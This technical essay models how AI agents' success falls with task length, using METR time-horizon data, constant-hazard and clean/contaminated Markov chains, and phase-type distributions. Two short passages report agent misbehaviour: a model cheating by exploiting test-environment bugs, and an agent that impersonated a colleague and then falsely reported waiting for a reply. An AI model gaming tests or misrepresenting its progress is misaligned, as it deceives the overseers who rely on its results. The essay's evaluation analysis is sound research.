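# Modelling AI agents' success against task length with absorbing Markov chains and phase-type distributions

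## Success curves, hazards and the constant-failure-rate model

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. A success curve plots the probability that an agent completes a task against the length of the task. People use these curves to compare AI models and to guess how reliable an agent will be on tasks it hasn't been tested on.

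The shape of the curve may also reflect how agents fail. Suppose an agent's run moves between a handful of conditions, some healthy and some not, until it either finishes the task or fails in a way it cannot undo. This process is an absorbing Markov chain, and the time it takes to get stuck has a phase-type distribution. Different arrangements of conditions can produce different curves, so we can check which ones match real agents' results, although two arrangements sometimes produce the same curve. The data behind most of this work come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

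### How METR measures task length and success

Task length is the time a skilled human needs for the task, not the time the agent takes, which is usually several times less. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks: 66 single-step items that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 software tasks of one minute to 30 hours, and 7 machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-card code that speeds up a trading simulator.

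METR hired software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists and timed them doing the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times (an average taken on a log scale, which suits times that range from seconds to days). The researchers had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers counted every attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, they set the pass mark at human performance.

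The fit comes next. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, the standard S-shaped curve for probabilities, to success against the logarithm of task length. Written in terms of the length t itself, it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit supplies two numbers per agent. At t = h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls with length. Solving for the length at which success has probability p gives

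p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

and so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With β = 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to β between about 0.77 and 1. OpenAI's o3, among the strongest models they tested, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes.

These numbers have two weaknesses that matter later. First, the task lengths are noisy. In a technical note of March 2026, METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47% but barely changes how fast they double from model to model. Second, the logistic curve is sensitive to failures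 on trivial tasks. When METR altered the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. With a few odd failures on short tasks removed, the fitted curve could drop more steeply on long ones.

Horizons have grown quickly since o3. In January, METR (2026) replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, a larger one of about 230 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours on that suite in early 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. By 8 May, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In June, METR (2026) reported that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how evaluators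 detected and scored runs in which the model cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), dates from 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the update puts recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human work week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. Human times for the new suite are mostly estimates, so the exact lengths are less reliable than those of 2025.

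### Survival function, hazard and half-life

Explaining why agents succeed less often on longer tasks is similar to a problem in medicine and engineering, where statisticians study how long patients or machines last. This section uses the vocabulary of their field, survival analysis.

The survival function S(t) is the probability that a run has not failed by time t. It starts at 1 and never increases. The hazard is the probability of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 80 survive the first hour and 60 survive both hours. Twenty runs fail in each hour, but the hazard rises from 20% (20 of 100) to 25% (20 of 80).

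Either function determines the other. In discrete steps, the hazard at step n is 1 − S(n)/S(n−1), and S(n) is the product of the survival chances, one minus the hazard, over all the steps so far. In continuous time the hazard becomes a rate, λ(t), and the same relations read

λ(t) = −S′(t) / S(t)  and  S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du)

On a graph of S with a logarithmic vertical axis and a linear time axis, the hazard is how steeply the curve falls. A straight line means a constant hazard, a curve that flattens out means a falling hazard, and a curve that steepens means a rising one.

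If the hazard is a constant λ, then S(t) = exp(−λt), and survival halves over every interval of length ln 2/λ, the half-life. Any survival curve that falls below one half has a median, the time at which half the runs have failed. But only a constant hazard makes the median also the time in which half of the remaining runs fail, from any starting point.

METR's logistic curve also has a hazard if we read it as a survival function. For β = 1 the hazard is 1/(h + t), which halves between the start and the 50% horizon h and keeps falling. It also falls throughout for β below 1, but for β above 1 it rises and then falls. The logistic form rules out a constant hazard whatever the data, so a falling hazard in a logistic fit is weak evidence that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

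METR recorded passes and failures on many separate tasks of different lengths, not the times at which runs of one long task went wrong. Treating success on one-hour tasks as survival through the first hour of a four-hour task therefore requires the prefix assumption, which is that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task of that length. The rest of this section depends on this assumption.

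### One working state and one failed state

A Markov chain is a system that moves at random among a set of states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. A state is absorbing if the chain can never leave it, and transient if the chain eventually leaves it for good.

The smallest chain of any use here has one of each. Call the transient state "working" and the absorbing one "failed", and let one step stand for one minute of human task time. At each step a working run fails with probability f and carries on with probability 1 − f:

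| From | To working | To failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working | 1 − f | f |
| Failed | 0 | 1 |

The hazard is f at every step, so the chance that a run is still working after n steps is (1 − f)ⁿ. With one-minute steps, a run succeeds at an n-minute task if it is still working after n steps, so (1 − f)ⁿ is also the success curve. For a half-life of one hour, f is about 1.15% per minute, and runs last about 87 minutes on average before failing. The average exceeds the half-life because a minority of runs last a very long time.

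### Ord's proposal

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that this two-state picture is roughly right for METR's agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that each agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would need for the task. The success curve is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/half-life)

and METR's 50% horizon is the half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length squares the probability of success.

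His rationale starts from subtasks. If an agent must complete many parts in sequence, each with an independent chance of failure, the chances of success multiply, so success declines exponentially with the number of parts. This agrees with an observation in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. The parts need not be equal, because only the total human time affects the chance of success. With a half-life of one hour, a ten-minute part has an 89% chance of success, and six of them in a row give 50%. A twenty-minute part (79%) followed by forty one-minute parts (98.9% each) also gives 50%.

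Under this model, the horizon for success probability p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the horizon for probability q. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. An agent with a half-life of one hour is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 52 seconds. Ord calculated that, at the seven-month doubling time Kwa and colleagues had found, each further "nine" of reliability arrives about two years after the last. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the same arithmetic gives about one year.

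The constant-failure-rate model also accounts for why the 50% and 80% horizons in METR's data double at nearly the same pace. If each new generation of models halves the hazard, the horizons at all success rates double. The constant rate also explains why an agent that can do a day's work may not manage two days' work by carrying on. If it has a 50% chance of getting through one day without failing, it has only a 25% chance of getting through two.

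### How well it fits

Ord plotted exponential curves alongside METR's logistic curves on METR's results for six agents. The exponential fit better for some agents and worse for others, and he judged the two about equally good overall. He gave the exponential a higher prior probability because it has one free parameter per agent, while the logistic has two. He did not run a formal statistical comparison but said someone should. Researchers who have since compared the curves disagree about which fits better.

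A plot of this kind cannot settle the matter, as a side-by-side comparison of the curves shows. Both curves here have a 50% horizon of one hour, and the logistic has β = 1.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Logistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 71% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 11% |

Up to the horizon, the curves differ by about four percentage points, which is small compared with the noise in the data. They diverge at task lengths several times the horizon. For a strong agent, these lengths are among the longest in METR's data, where there are the fewest tasks and the human times are least certain.

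Ord offered one numerical check of the constant-hazard model, which predicts a ratio of 0.32 between the 80% and 50% horizons. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the version of the data he used, METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this within the margin of error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a somewhat favorable test case, since the ratios for all of METR's models ranged from about 0.17 to 0.25, and its ratio is the closest to the prediction. However, the ratio comes from a logistic fit, and odd failures on trivial tasks lower the fitted 80% horizon. METR found that reasonable alternative curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%. Corrections of that size could close the gap, so the ratio is weak evidence either way.

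Human success, by contrast, declines more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. People in METR's data succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would predict 0.4% success. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it, so it understates the gap.) Perhaps people are better at going back and correcting a subtask that went wrong. Ord also noted that the slow decline could come from pooling people of different ability. A mixture of exponential curves with different half-lives declines more slowly than any single exponential, because the remaining successes at longer lengths come increasingly from the stronger people.

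The same thing can happen with tasks. Ord noted that some tasks are probably harder per minute than others, which would give the pooled curve a thicker tail even if the hazard within each task were constant. METR's results suggest that these differences are large. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes succeeded every time on roughly a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin flip, six runs would all have succeeded on only one task in 64.

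A task's difficulty for an AI may not rise evenly with human minutes either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from data on 26 AIs and 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. An agent's chance of failure per human minute would then depend on how long the task takes a human.

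Ord claimed only that the failure rate appears roughly constant and that the data did not yet justify a more elaborate model. He left open whether this holds outside METR's suite. He wanted the constant hazard to serve as a baseline, so that departures from it might show what agents do wrong or right.

A constant hazard is odd even as a baseline, because it means that a run three hours into a task is as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just begun. Ord himself called this surprising for a reasoning agent. He took the good fit as a hint that agents recover poorly from mistakes, so that a single slip loses the run. Yet agents do recover, and increasingly so. When Kwa and colleagues sorted a sample of failed runs by cause, 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for OpenAI's later o1. METR's prototype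 of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only in light of what one has already tried. Such a run is sometimes on track, sometimes wrong without any sign of it, and sometimes busy undoing an error, and its chance of failing in the next minute ought to depend on which. Surviving runs may settle into a steady mixture of these conditions, with a steady overall rate of failure, but it remains unclear why an agent that makes and repairs mistakes should behave as if it had only one working state.

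## Setting up the chain and computing success from it

A chain with one working state has no place for a mistake that an agent makes and later repairs. A second working state gives it one. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a chain with states they call clean, contaminated and failed. A clean run has no uncorrected error in it. A contaminated run has one but can still recover, and a failed run cannot. At each step an error enters a clean run with probability q, and a contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails for good with probability b:

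| From | To clean | To contaminated | To failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Wang and colleagues set q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, and compare r = 0 with r = 0.25. These values are illustrative and were not estimated from real agents. The chain is small enough that we can work out everything about it by hand.

To build a chain for real agents, the modeller must choose the states, the quantity that serves as time, the event that ends a run, and the final states that count as success.

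### States, clock, ending and score

A good state groups moments at which runs have the same prospects, but those prospects aren't always clear from a run's log. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy it and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Each of those turns looks like ordinary waiting on its own, so someone has to read the run from the start to see that it was contaminated.

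The alternative is to define states from the steps recorded in the log. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, software that sorts an agent's steps into groups such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry" and treats each group as a state. These states are easy to count, but a tool call in a run that is going well and a tool call in one that is bound to fail can be assigned to the same state.

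There is some evidence that contamination really occurs. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two datasets, the fault entered a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run later. In 74 of the 95 runs, agents kept the faulty information and reused it. The study had no human annotator to compare with the model, but in 59% of the 88 runs the model placed the fault within one step of where earlier human labellers had put the decisive mistake.

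These runs can't be used to estimate the recovery probability r, though, because the annotator recorded the earliest fault that went on to cause each failure, which excludes any fault that was repaired. So although no response in these runs fully removed the faulty information, this doesn't show that r is close to zero. An estimate of r has to include errors that agents did repair, many of which will be in successful runs.

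The clock can count agent steps or human minutes. A step usually means one agent turn, with one piece of reasoning and one action, as in *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents. An advantage of using steps is that the log records every transition. However, the number of steps depends partly on how badly the run is going. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty. If we plotted success against steps taken, long runs would seem to fail because of their length, when in fact errors had made them long.

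Human minutes avoid this problem because a task's length is fixed before the agent starts. They are also the only unit of time available for METR's success curves. But a transition "per human minute" doesn't correspond to anything we can observe in a log.

Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty in some kinds of work. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open-source models on 396 tasks and gave partial credit for completed subtasks. On software tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 for tasks of up to five minutes to 0.44 for tasks of two hours or more. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. They estimated human time and agent steps separately for each task because a pilot study showed that the two can diverge a lot between domains. A chain that measures time in human minutes would need different transition probabilities for each domain.

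Whether the hazard is constant can depend on whether time is measured in agent steps or human minutes. If agents take a fixed number of steps per human minute, switching between the two only changes the hazard's units. If agents take fewer steps per human minute as tasks get longer, a constant hazard per step becomes a falling hazard per human minute.

The event that ends a run is, in principle, a failure from which the agent cannot recover, but researchers can only observe that it did not recover. *Failure as a Process* says explicitly that it uses "unrecoverable" in this weaker sense. A better agent might well recover from errors that an older one never recovered from, so the definition of the failed state may have to change from model to model.

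Some runs end for reasons unrelated to the agent's work. In Khanal and colleagues' experiments, a run stops when the agent declares itself finished or reaches a step limit. Wang and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter had crashed 26 of 58 failed runs in one part of a public dataset. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Counting such crashes as ordinary failures would inflate b. They should have their own absorbing state, or the modeller can treat them as censored, which means using each run only up to the moment it stopped.

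The remaining choice is which final states count as success. A run that reaches the end of its task while contaminated has not entered the failed state, but its answer may be wrong. This seems to be the usual way to fail, since 72 of the 95 failed runs ended with a wrong output and the other 23 with no answer. Whether a contaminated run passes depends on how much the grader checks.

### Surviving a task and finishing within a budget

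Researchers use absorbing chains for agents in two ways, and it is easy to mix them up.

In the survival set-up, failure is the only absorbing state. For a task of length L, the chain runs for L time steps, and the agent succeeds if it has not failed by then. The probability of success therefore falls as L grows. Ord's constant-hazard model and the clean/contaminated chain are both of this type. Comparing tasks of different lengths this way requires the prefix assumption.

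In the step-budget set-up, success and failure are both absorbing states. The task is fixed, and the number of steps the agent may take varies. A larger budget gives a run more time to finish, so cumulative success rises until it levels off at the probability that the run ever succeeds.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step. In the step-budget column below, it also has a 4% chance of finishing the task at each step.

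| Steps | Survival set-up: success on a task of this length | Step-budget set-up: success within this many steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 32% |
| 50 | 61% | 74% |
| 100 | 37% | 80% |
| 200 | 13% | 80% |

The literature uses the term "reliability decay curve" for two different curves. Khanal and colleagues define it as the probability that several repeated attempts at a task all succeed, plotted against the time the task takes a human. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses the same term for cumulative success within a step budget, which cannot fall as the budget grows. Readers comparing published curves can tell the two apart by the horizontal axis.

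### The fundamental matrix

Most of the formulas for absorbing chains are in Kemeny and Snell (1976), in *Finite Markov Chains*, a reprint of a textbook from 1960. They start by sorting the states into transient and absorbing ones, which splits the table of transition probabilities into four blocks:

| From | To transient states | To absorbing states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transient states | Q | R |
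| Absorbing states | 0 | I |

Q holds the probabilities of moving between transient states, and R holds the probabilities of moving from a transient state to an absorbing one. I is the identity matrix because the chain never leaves an absorbing state.

Multiplying Q by itself gives the probabilities for several steps at once. The entry of Qⁿ in row i and column j is the probability that a run starting in state i is in state j after n steps. (This also makes it easy to change the size of a tick. If Q describes one minute, Q⁵ describes five.) Let α be the initial distribution, written as a row. Then αQⁿ lists the probabilities of being in each transient state after n steps, and their sum is the survival function:

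S(n) = αQⁿ**1**

where **1** is a column of ones.

The probability that a run has not been absorbed after n steps tends to zero as n grows. Kemeny and Snell prove this by choosing a number of steps m and a probability p > 0 such that a run starting from any transient state is absorbed within m steps with probability at least p. The probability of avoiding absorption is then at most 1 − p over m steps and at most (1 − p)ᵏ over km steps. This bound tends to zero as k grows, so Qⁿ also tends to zero.

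Now ask how many steps a run spends in each transient state before absorption. The expected number of visits to state j from state i is the probability of being there at step 0, plus the probability at step 1, and so on. Adding up the matrices does this for all pairs of states together:

N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + …

This is a geometric series, and it has the same kind of sum as the one for ordinary numbers, 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x). Multiply the first n terms by I − Q and almost everything cancels, leaving I − Qⁿ. Since Qⁿ tends to zero, the full series times I − Q equals I, and therefore

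N = (I − Q)⁻¹

This is the fundamental matrix. With a single working state, Q is the number 1 − f and N is 1/f, which gives the earlier average of about 87 minutes for an agent with a half-life of one hour.

For the clean/contaminated chain, the matrices are two by two:

I − Q = [ q, −q ; −r, r + b ]

N = (1/(qb)) × [ r + b, q ; r, q ]

The semicolons separate the rows, with the clean state first. The top row of N gives the expected number of steps that a run starting clean spends in each state, and adding its two entries gives the mean time to failure:

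mean time to failure = (q + b + r)/(qb)

| Recovery probability | Steps spent clean | Steps spent contaminated | Mean steps to failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r = 0 | 33.3 | 20 | 53.3 |
| r = 0.25 | 200 | 20 | 220 |

Recovery makes runs last four times as long on average, but the average time spent contaminated is still 1/b = 20 steps, because every run fails exactly once and each contaminated step carries a 5% risk of failure. Recovery spreads those 20 steps out, with clean stretches in between.

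A run might also begin contaminated, for instance because the agent misread the task. In 13 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, the fault was already present when the work was handed over, mostly because a managing agent had passed its team a garbled description. From a contaminated start, the mean time to failure is (q + r)/(qb), or 20 steps without recovery and 187 with it. In both cases, starting contaminated shortens the mean time to failure by 1/q, or about 33 steps, the average length of the clean stretch the run missed.

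Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on r. I think they reached this conclusion because of the range of values they tried. With r held at 0.25, halving the error rate q raises mean survival from 220 to 420 steps, so preventing errors also matters a great deal.

### How much runs vary around the mean

The length of a single run can differ greatly from the mean time to failure. We can derive the variance by considering what happens after the first step. Let τ be the column of mean absorption times, one for each starting state. Every run takes one step and then, unless it has reached an absorbing state, continues from its new state. So τ = **1** + Qτ, which gives τ = N**1**, the row sums of N.

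The same trick works for the mean squared times, m. If a run needs T′ more steps after its first, its squared time is (1 + T′)² = 1 + 2T′ + T′². Averaging over where the first step leads gives

m = **1** + 2Qτ + Qm

and, after solving for m and using the fact that NQ = N − I,

m = (2N − I)τ

The variance for each starting state is its entry in m minus the square of its entry in τ. If runs start in different states, the variance is the average of m over the initial distribution minus the square of the average of τ. Averaging the separate variances would leave out the differences in τ between starting states.

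For a chain that starts in the clean state, the number of steps to absorption has a mean of 53 and a standard deviation of 38 without recovery, and a mean of 220 and a standard deviation of 216 with recovery. A constant hazard with a mean of 220 would give a standard deviation of about 219.5, so by this measure the chain with recovery behaves almost like one with a single working state. Kemeny and Snell remark that variances of this size are common in absorbing chains, which makes means fairly unreliable as forecasts.

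### From the chain to a success curve

In the survival set-up, a general formula covers every way of scoring a run. Give each transient state a number between 0 and 1, the probability that a run passes if its task ends while it is in that state, and collect these numbers in a column s. Then

P(success on a task of length L) = αQᴸs

If every entry of s is 1, any run that has not failed passes, and the formula reduces to the survival function. If the clean state scores 1 and the contaminated state scores 0, only runs that end clean pass. If the test suite misses half of all lingering errors, the contaminated state scores 0.5. The entries can also be average marks, and the formula then gives the expected mark. However, a chain for marks like Khanal and colleagues' would need states that record which subtasks are complete.

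For runs that start clean, the chain gives these results:

| Task length in steps | Survives, r = 0 | Ends clean, r = 0 | Survives, r = 0.25 | Ends clean, r = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 95% | 74% | 97% | 88% |
| 50 | 43% | 22% | 81% | 73% |
| 100 | 11% | 5% | 64% | 58% |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 40% | 37% |

Recovery raises the chance that a run survives 100 steps from 0.11 to 0.64, and the chance that it ends clean from about 0.05 to 0.58. It also lowers the share of surviving runs that are contaminated from 57% to 9%.

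The strictness of the grader matters most for agents that recover badly. Without recovery, the chain's 50% horizon is about 44 steps if survival is enough to pass, but about 23 if the run has to end clean. With recovery, the horizons are about 153 and 132 steps. So the horizons measured on two benchmarks could differ by a factor of about two for an agent that recovers badly, and by much less for one that recovers well, even if each agent behaves the same way on both.

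### Success and failure as rival endings

When a chain has several absorbing states, we also want to know where runs end up. A run reaches a given absorbing state by visiting some transient state and leaving from there, so we multiply the expected visits by the exit probabilities:

B = NR

The entry of B in row i and column j is the probability that a run starting in state i ends in absorbing state j. In the clean/contaminated chain, every run eventually fails, so every entry of B is 1. The formula for B becomes useful in the step-budget set-up.

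To include the budget, add up the chances of exiting to success at each step from 1 to d. Let R₊ be the column of R for success, and let e be a row with a 1 for the starting state and zeros elsewhere. The sum of the first d terms of the geometric series is (I − Qᵈ)N, so

P(success within d steps) = e(I − Qᵈ)NR₊

As d grows, Qᵈ goes to zero and this approaches eNR₊, the probability of ever succeeding. In the earlier example, with a 4% chance of finishing and a 1% chance of failing per step, N is 1/0.05 = 20 and the limit is 20 × 0.04 = 80%.

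Software engineers have used this set-up for decades. *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model* (Cheung, 1980) applied it to ordinary programs, with modules as the states. *How Different Architecture Based Software Reliability Models Are Related?* (Goševa-Popstojanova, Trivedi and Mathur, 2000) explains the construction. Each module works correctly with some probability and then passes control to another module. If it fails, the run goes to an absorbing failure state. A second absorbing state stands for correct output, and the fundamental matrix gives the probability of reaching it, including by paths that repeat a loop any number of times. Cheung developed the model because a program with known bugs can still be reliable for users whose requests never touch the defective parts. Similarly, an agent's success rate depends on the mix of tasks as well as the agent. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025)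 used the same matrices for a loop in which a language model keeps revising its output until a verifier accepts it.

The step-budget set-up can include task length too, but the modeller has to add it, and the result depends on how. One way is to require a fixed number of stages. Kemeny and Snell give the example of college students who each year flunk out with probability 0.2, repeat the year with probability 0.1, or move up with probability 0.7. A freshman spends 0.52 years as a senior on average, counting those who never get that far, so the probability of graduating is 0.52 × 0.7, or about 37%. Equivalently, a student eventually passes each year with probability 0.7/0.9 and has four years to pass, so the probability of graduating is (0.7/0.9)⁴. With L stages it would be (0.7/0.9)ᴸ, an exponential success curve like Ord's.

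Another way is to let a task finish at random. Suppose a task of length L finishes with probability 1/L at each step, so that it takes L steps on average if nothing goes wrong, and fails with probability f at each step. The probability of ever succeeding is then

(1/L) / (1/L + f) = 1/(1 + fL)

This is exactly METR's logistic curve with β = 1 and a 50% horizon of 1/f. If we treat that curve as a survival function, its hazard falls with task length, even though the chance of failure per step in this chain is constant. The successes at large L come mostly from runs that happened to finish early. I don't think this is a realistic model of long tasks, since a 100-step task would have about a 10% chance of ending within ten steps. But it shows that the choice of set-up can change the shape of a success curve even when the way the agent fails stays the same.

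### Do agents have too much memory for a Markov chain?

All of these formulas assume the Markov property, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current state. They also assume that the transition probabilities stay the same throughout the run. A run that has been contaminated for fifty steps therefore has the same chance of recovering on the next step as one that has just become contaminated.

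An obvious objection to the Markov assumption is that an agent's history can affect what it does next. Its earlier actions and their results stay in its context (the text the model reads before each turn), and it may also keep notes and leave files half changed. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent's dynamics may be non-Markov, and they collect evidence that history matters. In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong earlier outputs into a model's history and found that its later accuracy dropped. In another dataset, file edits by a GPT-4 agent eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The edit figures are observational, and task difficulty could explain some of the gap, since harder tasks produce both more failed edits and more trouble afterwards. Task difficulty is a less likely explanation for the accuracy drop in the experiment,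 because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

This evidence counts against a chain with one working state, but not against Markov chains in general, because we can include the relevant part of the past in the state. Kemeny and Snell set an exercise that shows how. A walker moves at random among five positions, except that on reaching the first position it stays there for two more steps and then moves on. Its next move from the first position depends on how long it has been there, so the process is not a Markov chain if the states are just the five positions. Splitting the first position into "just arrived", "one step later" and "two steps later" gives seven states and makes the process a Markov chain.

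The clean/contaminated chain works the same way. Suppose an observer can see only whether a run is working or has failed. A new run cannot fail on its first step, because an error has to enter first, but without recovery, a run still working after 100 steps has a 2.8% chance of failing on the next one. The run's age therefore helps this observer predict failure, but it would not help if the observer could also see whether a working run was clean or contaminated.

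Suppose an error gets harder to undo once the agent has built on it. We can model this by splitting the "contaminated" state into a fresh state and an entrenched one. At each step, a run in the fresh state recovers with probability 0.25 and becomes entrenched with probability 0.1, while a run in the entrenched state never recovers. If both states carry the same 5% risk of failure per step, the mean time to failure drops from 220 steps to 109, so leaving out this modest amount of memory would roughly double the estimate.

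Sometimes designers can remove the memory instead. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that breaks the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into single moves and uses voting to catch errors. Across various models, the error rate per move stayed stable as more disks made the puzzle longer. One working state may be enough for a system like that. However, few real tasks divide so neatly, and most agents can see their history as they work.

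Enlarging the states adds probabilities to estimate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* fits chains with six transient states and two absorbing ones, so each chain has 42 free probabilities (seven for each transient state). If the next step depended on the last two states instead of one, each pair would become a state of its own, and the count would rise to 252. Even 42 can be hard to estimate precisely. In one of the paper's chains, built from published summaries of agent failures, the estimated probability of going straight from "retry" to success is 3.4%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 9.2%.

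Letting the transition probabilities change during a run also means estimating more of them, since each period needs its own set. This may not always be necessary. Agents running a simulated vending business did break down on long runs, but Wang and colleagues note that the breakdowns didn't coincide with the context filling up, which would have been the natural reason for the probabilities to change.

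We could make the state the entire history of the run. The Markov property would then hold trivially, but hardly any two runs would pass through the same state, so we would have too few repeated transitions to estimate their probabilities. A modeller has to stop adding states while enough runs still pass through each one, and accept that the chain leaves out some of the agent's memory.

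## Phase-type distributions and the curves they can produce

Each extra state requires more data, but it also widens the range of success curves that a chain can produce. In the survival set-up, these curves are the survival functions of phase-type distributions, a term the mathematician Marcel Neuts introduced in 1975. *Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis* (Nielsen, Nielson and colleagues, 2012) follows Neuts in defining a distribution as phase-type if it describes how long some finite Markov chain takes to reach a single absorbing state that it is certain to reach. The chain's transient states are the phases. The idea goes back to A. K. Erlang, who in the early 20th century modelled a waiting time as a fixed number of stages in a row. Neuts let the chain move between stages in any order.

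### Discrete and continuous formulas

A discrete phase-type distribution counts steps, while a continuous one allows a run to fail at any moment.

In the continuous version, rates replace transition probabilities. Let T be the matrix whose off-diagonal entry in row i and column j is the rate of moving from phase i to phase j, and whose diagonal entries are minus the total rate of leaving each phase. (Many authors call this matrix S, but here S(t) is the survival function.) The part of the leaving rate that doesn't lead to another phase leads to failure, so the column of exit rates is x = −T**1**.

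Over a very short time δ, the transition probabilities among the phases are I + Tδ. Multiplying t/δ of these matrices together and letting δ shrink gives the matrix exponential

exp(Tt) = I + Tt + (Tt)²/2! + (Tt)³/3! + …

which takes the place of Qⁿ. With α as the initial distribution, R as the column of exit probabilities and N as the fundamental matrix, the two sets of formulas are:

| | Discrete | Continuous |
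| --- | --- | --- |
| Survival | αQⁿ**1** | α exp(Tt) **1** |
| Probability or density of failure | αQⁿ⁻¹R | α exp(Tt) x |
| Hazard | αQⁿ⁻¹R / αQⁿ⁻¹**1** | α exp(Tt) x / α exp(Tt) **1** |
| Mean | αN**1** | α(−T)⁻¹**1** |
| Higher moments | E[X(X−1)…(X−k+1)] = k! αNᵏQᵏ⁻¹**1** | E[Xᵏ] = k! α(−T)⁻ᵏ**1** |

Two published formulas for the moments are correct only for the mean. Nielsen and colleagues leave out the factor Qᵏ⁻¹, and *Phase-type distributions in population genetics* (Hobolth, Siri-Jégousse and Bladt, 2018) leaves out the k! factor.

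*A Review on Phase-Type Distributions and Their Use in Risk Theory* (Bladt, 2005) derives the density by following a single run. The run starts in phase i with probability αᵢ, is in phase j at time t with probability given by the (i, j) entry of exp(Tt), and then fails at rate xⱼ. Summing over i and j gives the density, α exp(Tt) x. Dividing this by the survival function gives the hazard, which is the average exit rate of the runs still going. The hazard can change over time even though every rate in the chain is constant, because the surviving runs' mix of phases changes.

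### One chain in both forms

Take the clean/contaminated chain with recovery (q = 0.03, r = 0.25, b = 0.05). The simplest translation reads each probability per step as a rate per unit of time:

Q = [ 0.97, 0.03 ; 0.25, 0.70 ]

T = Q − I = [ −0.03, 0.03 ; 0.25, −0.30 ]

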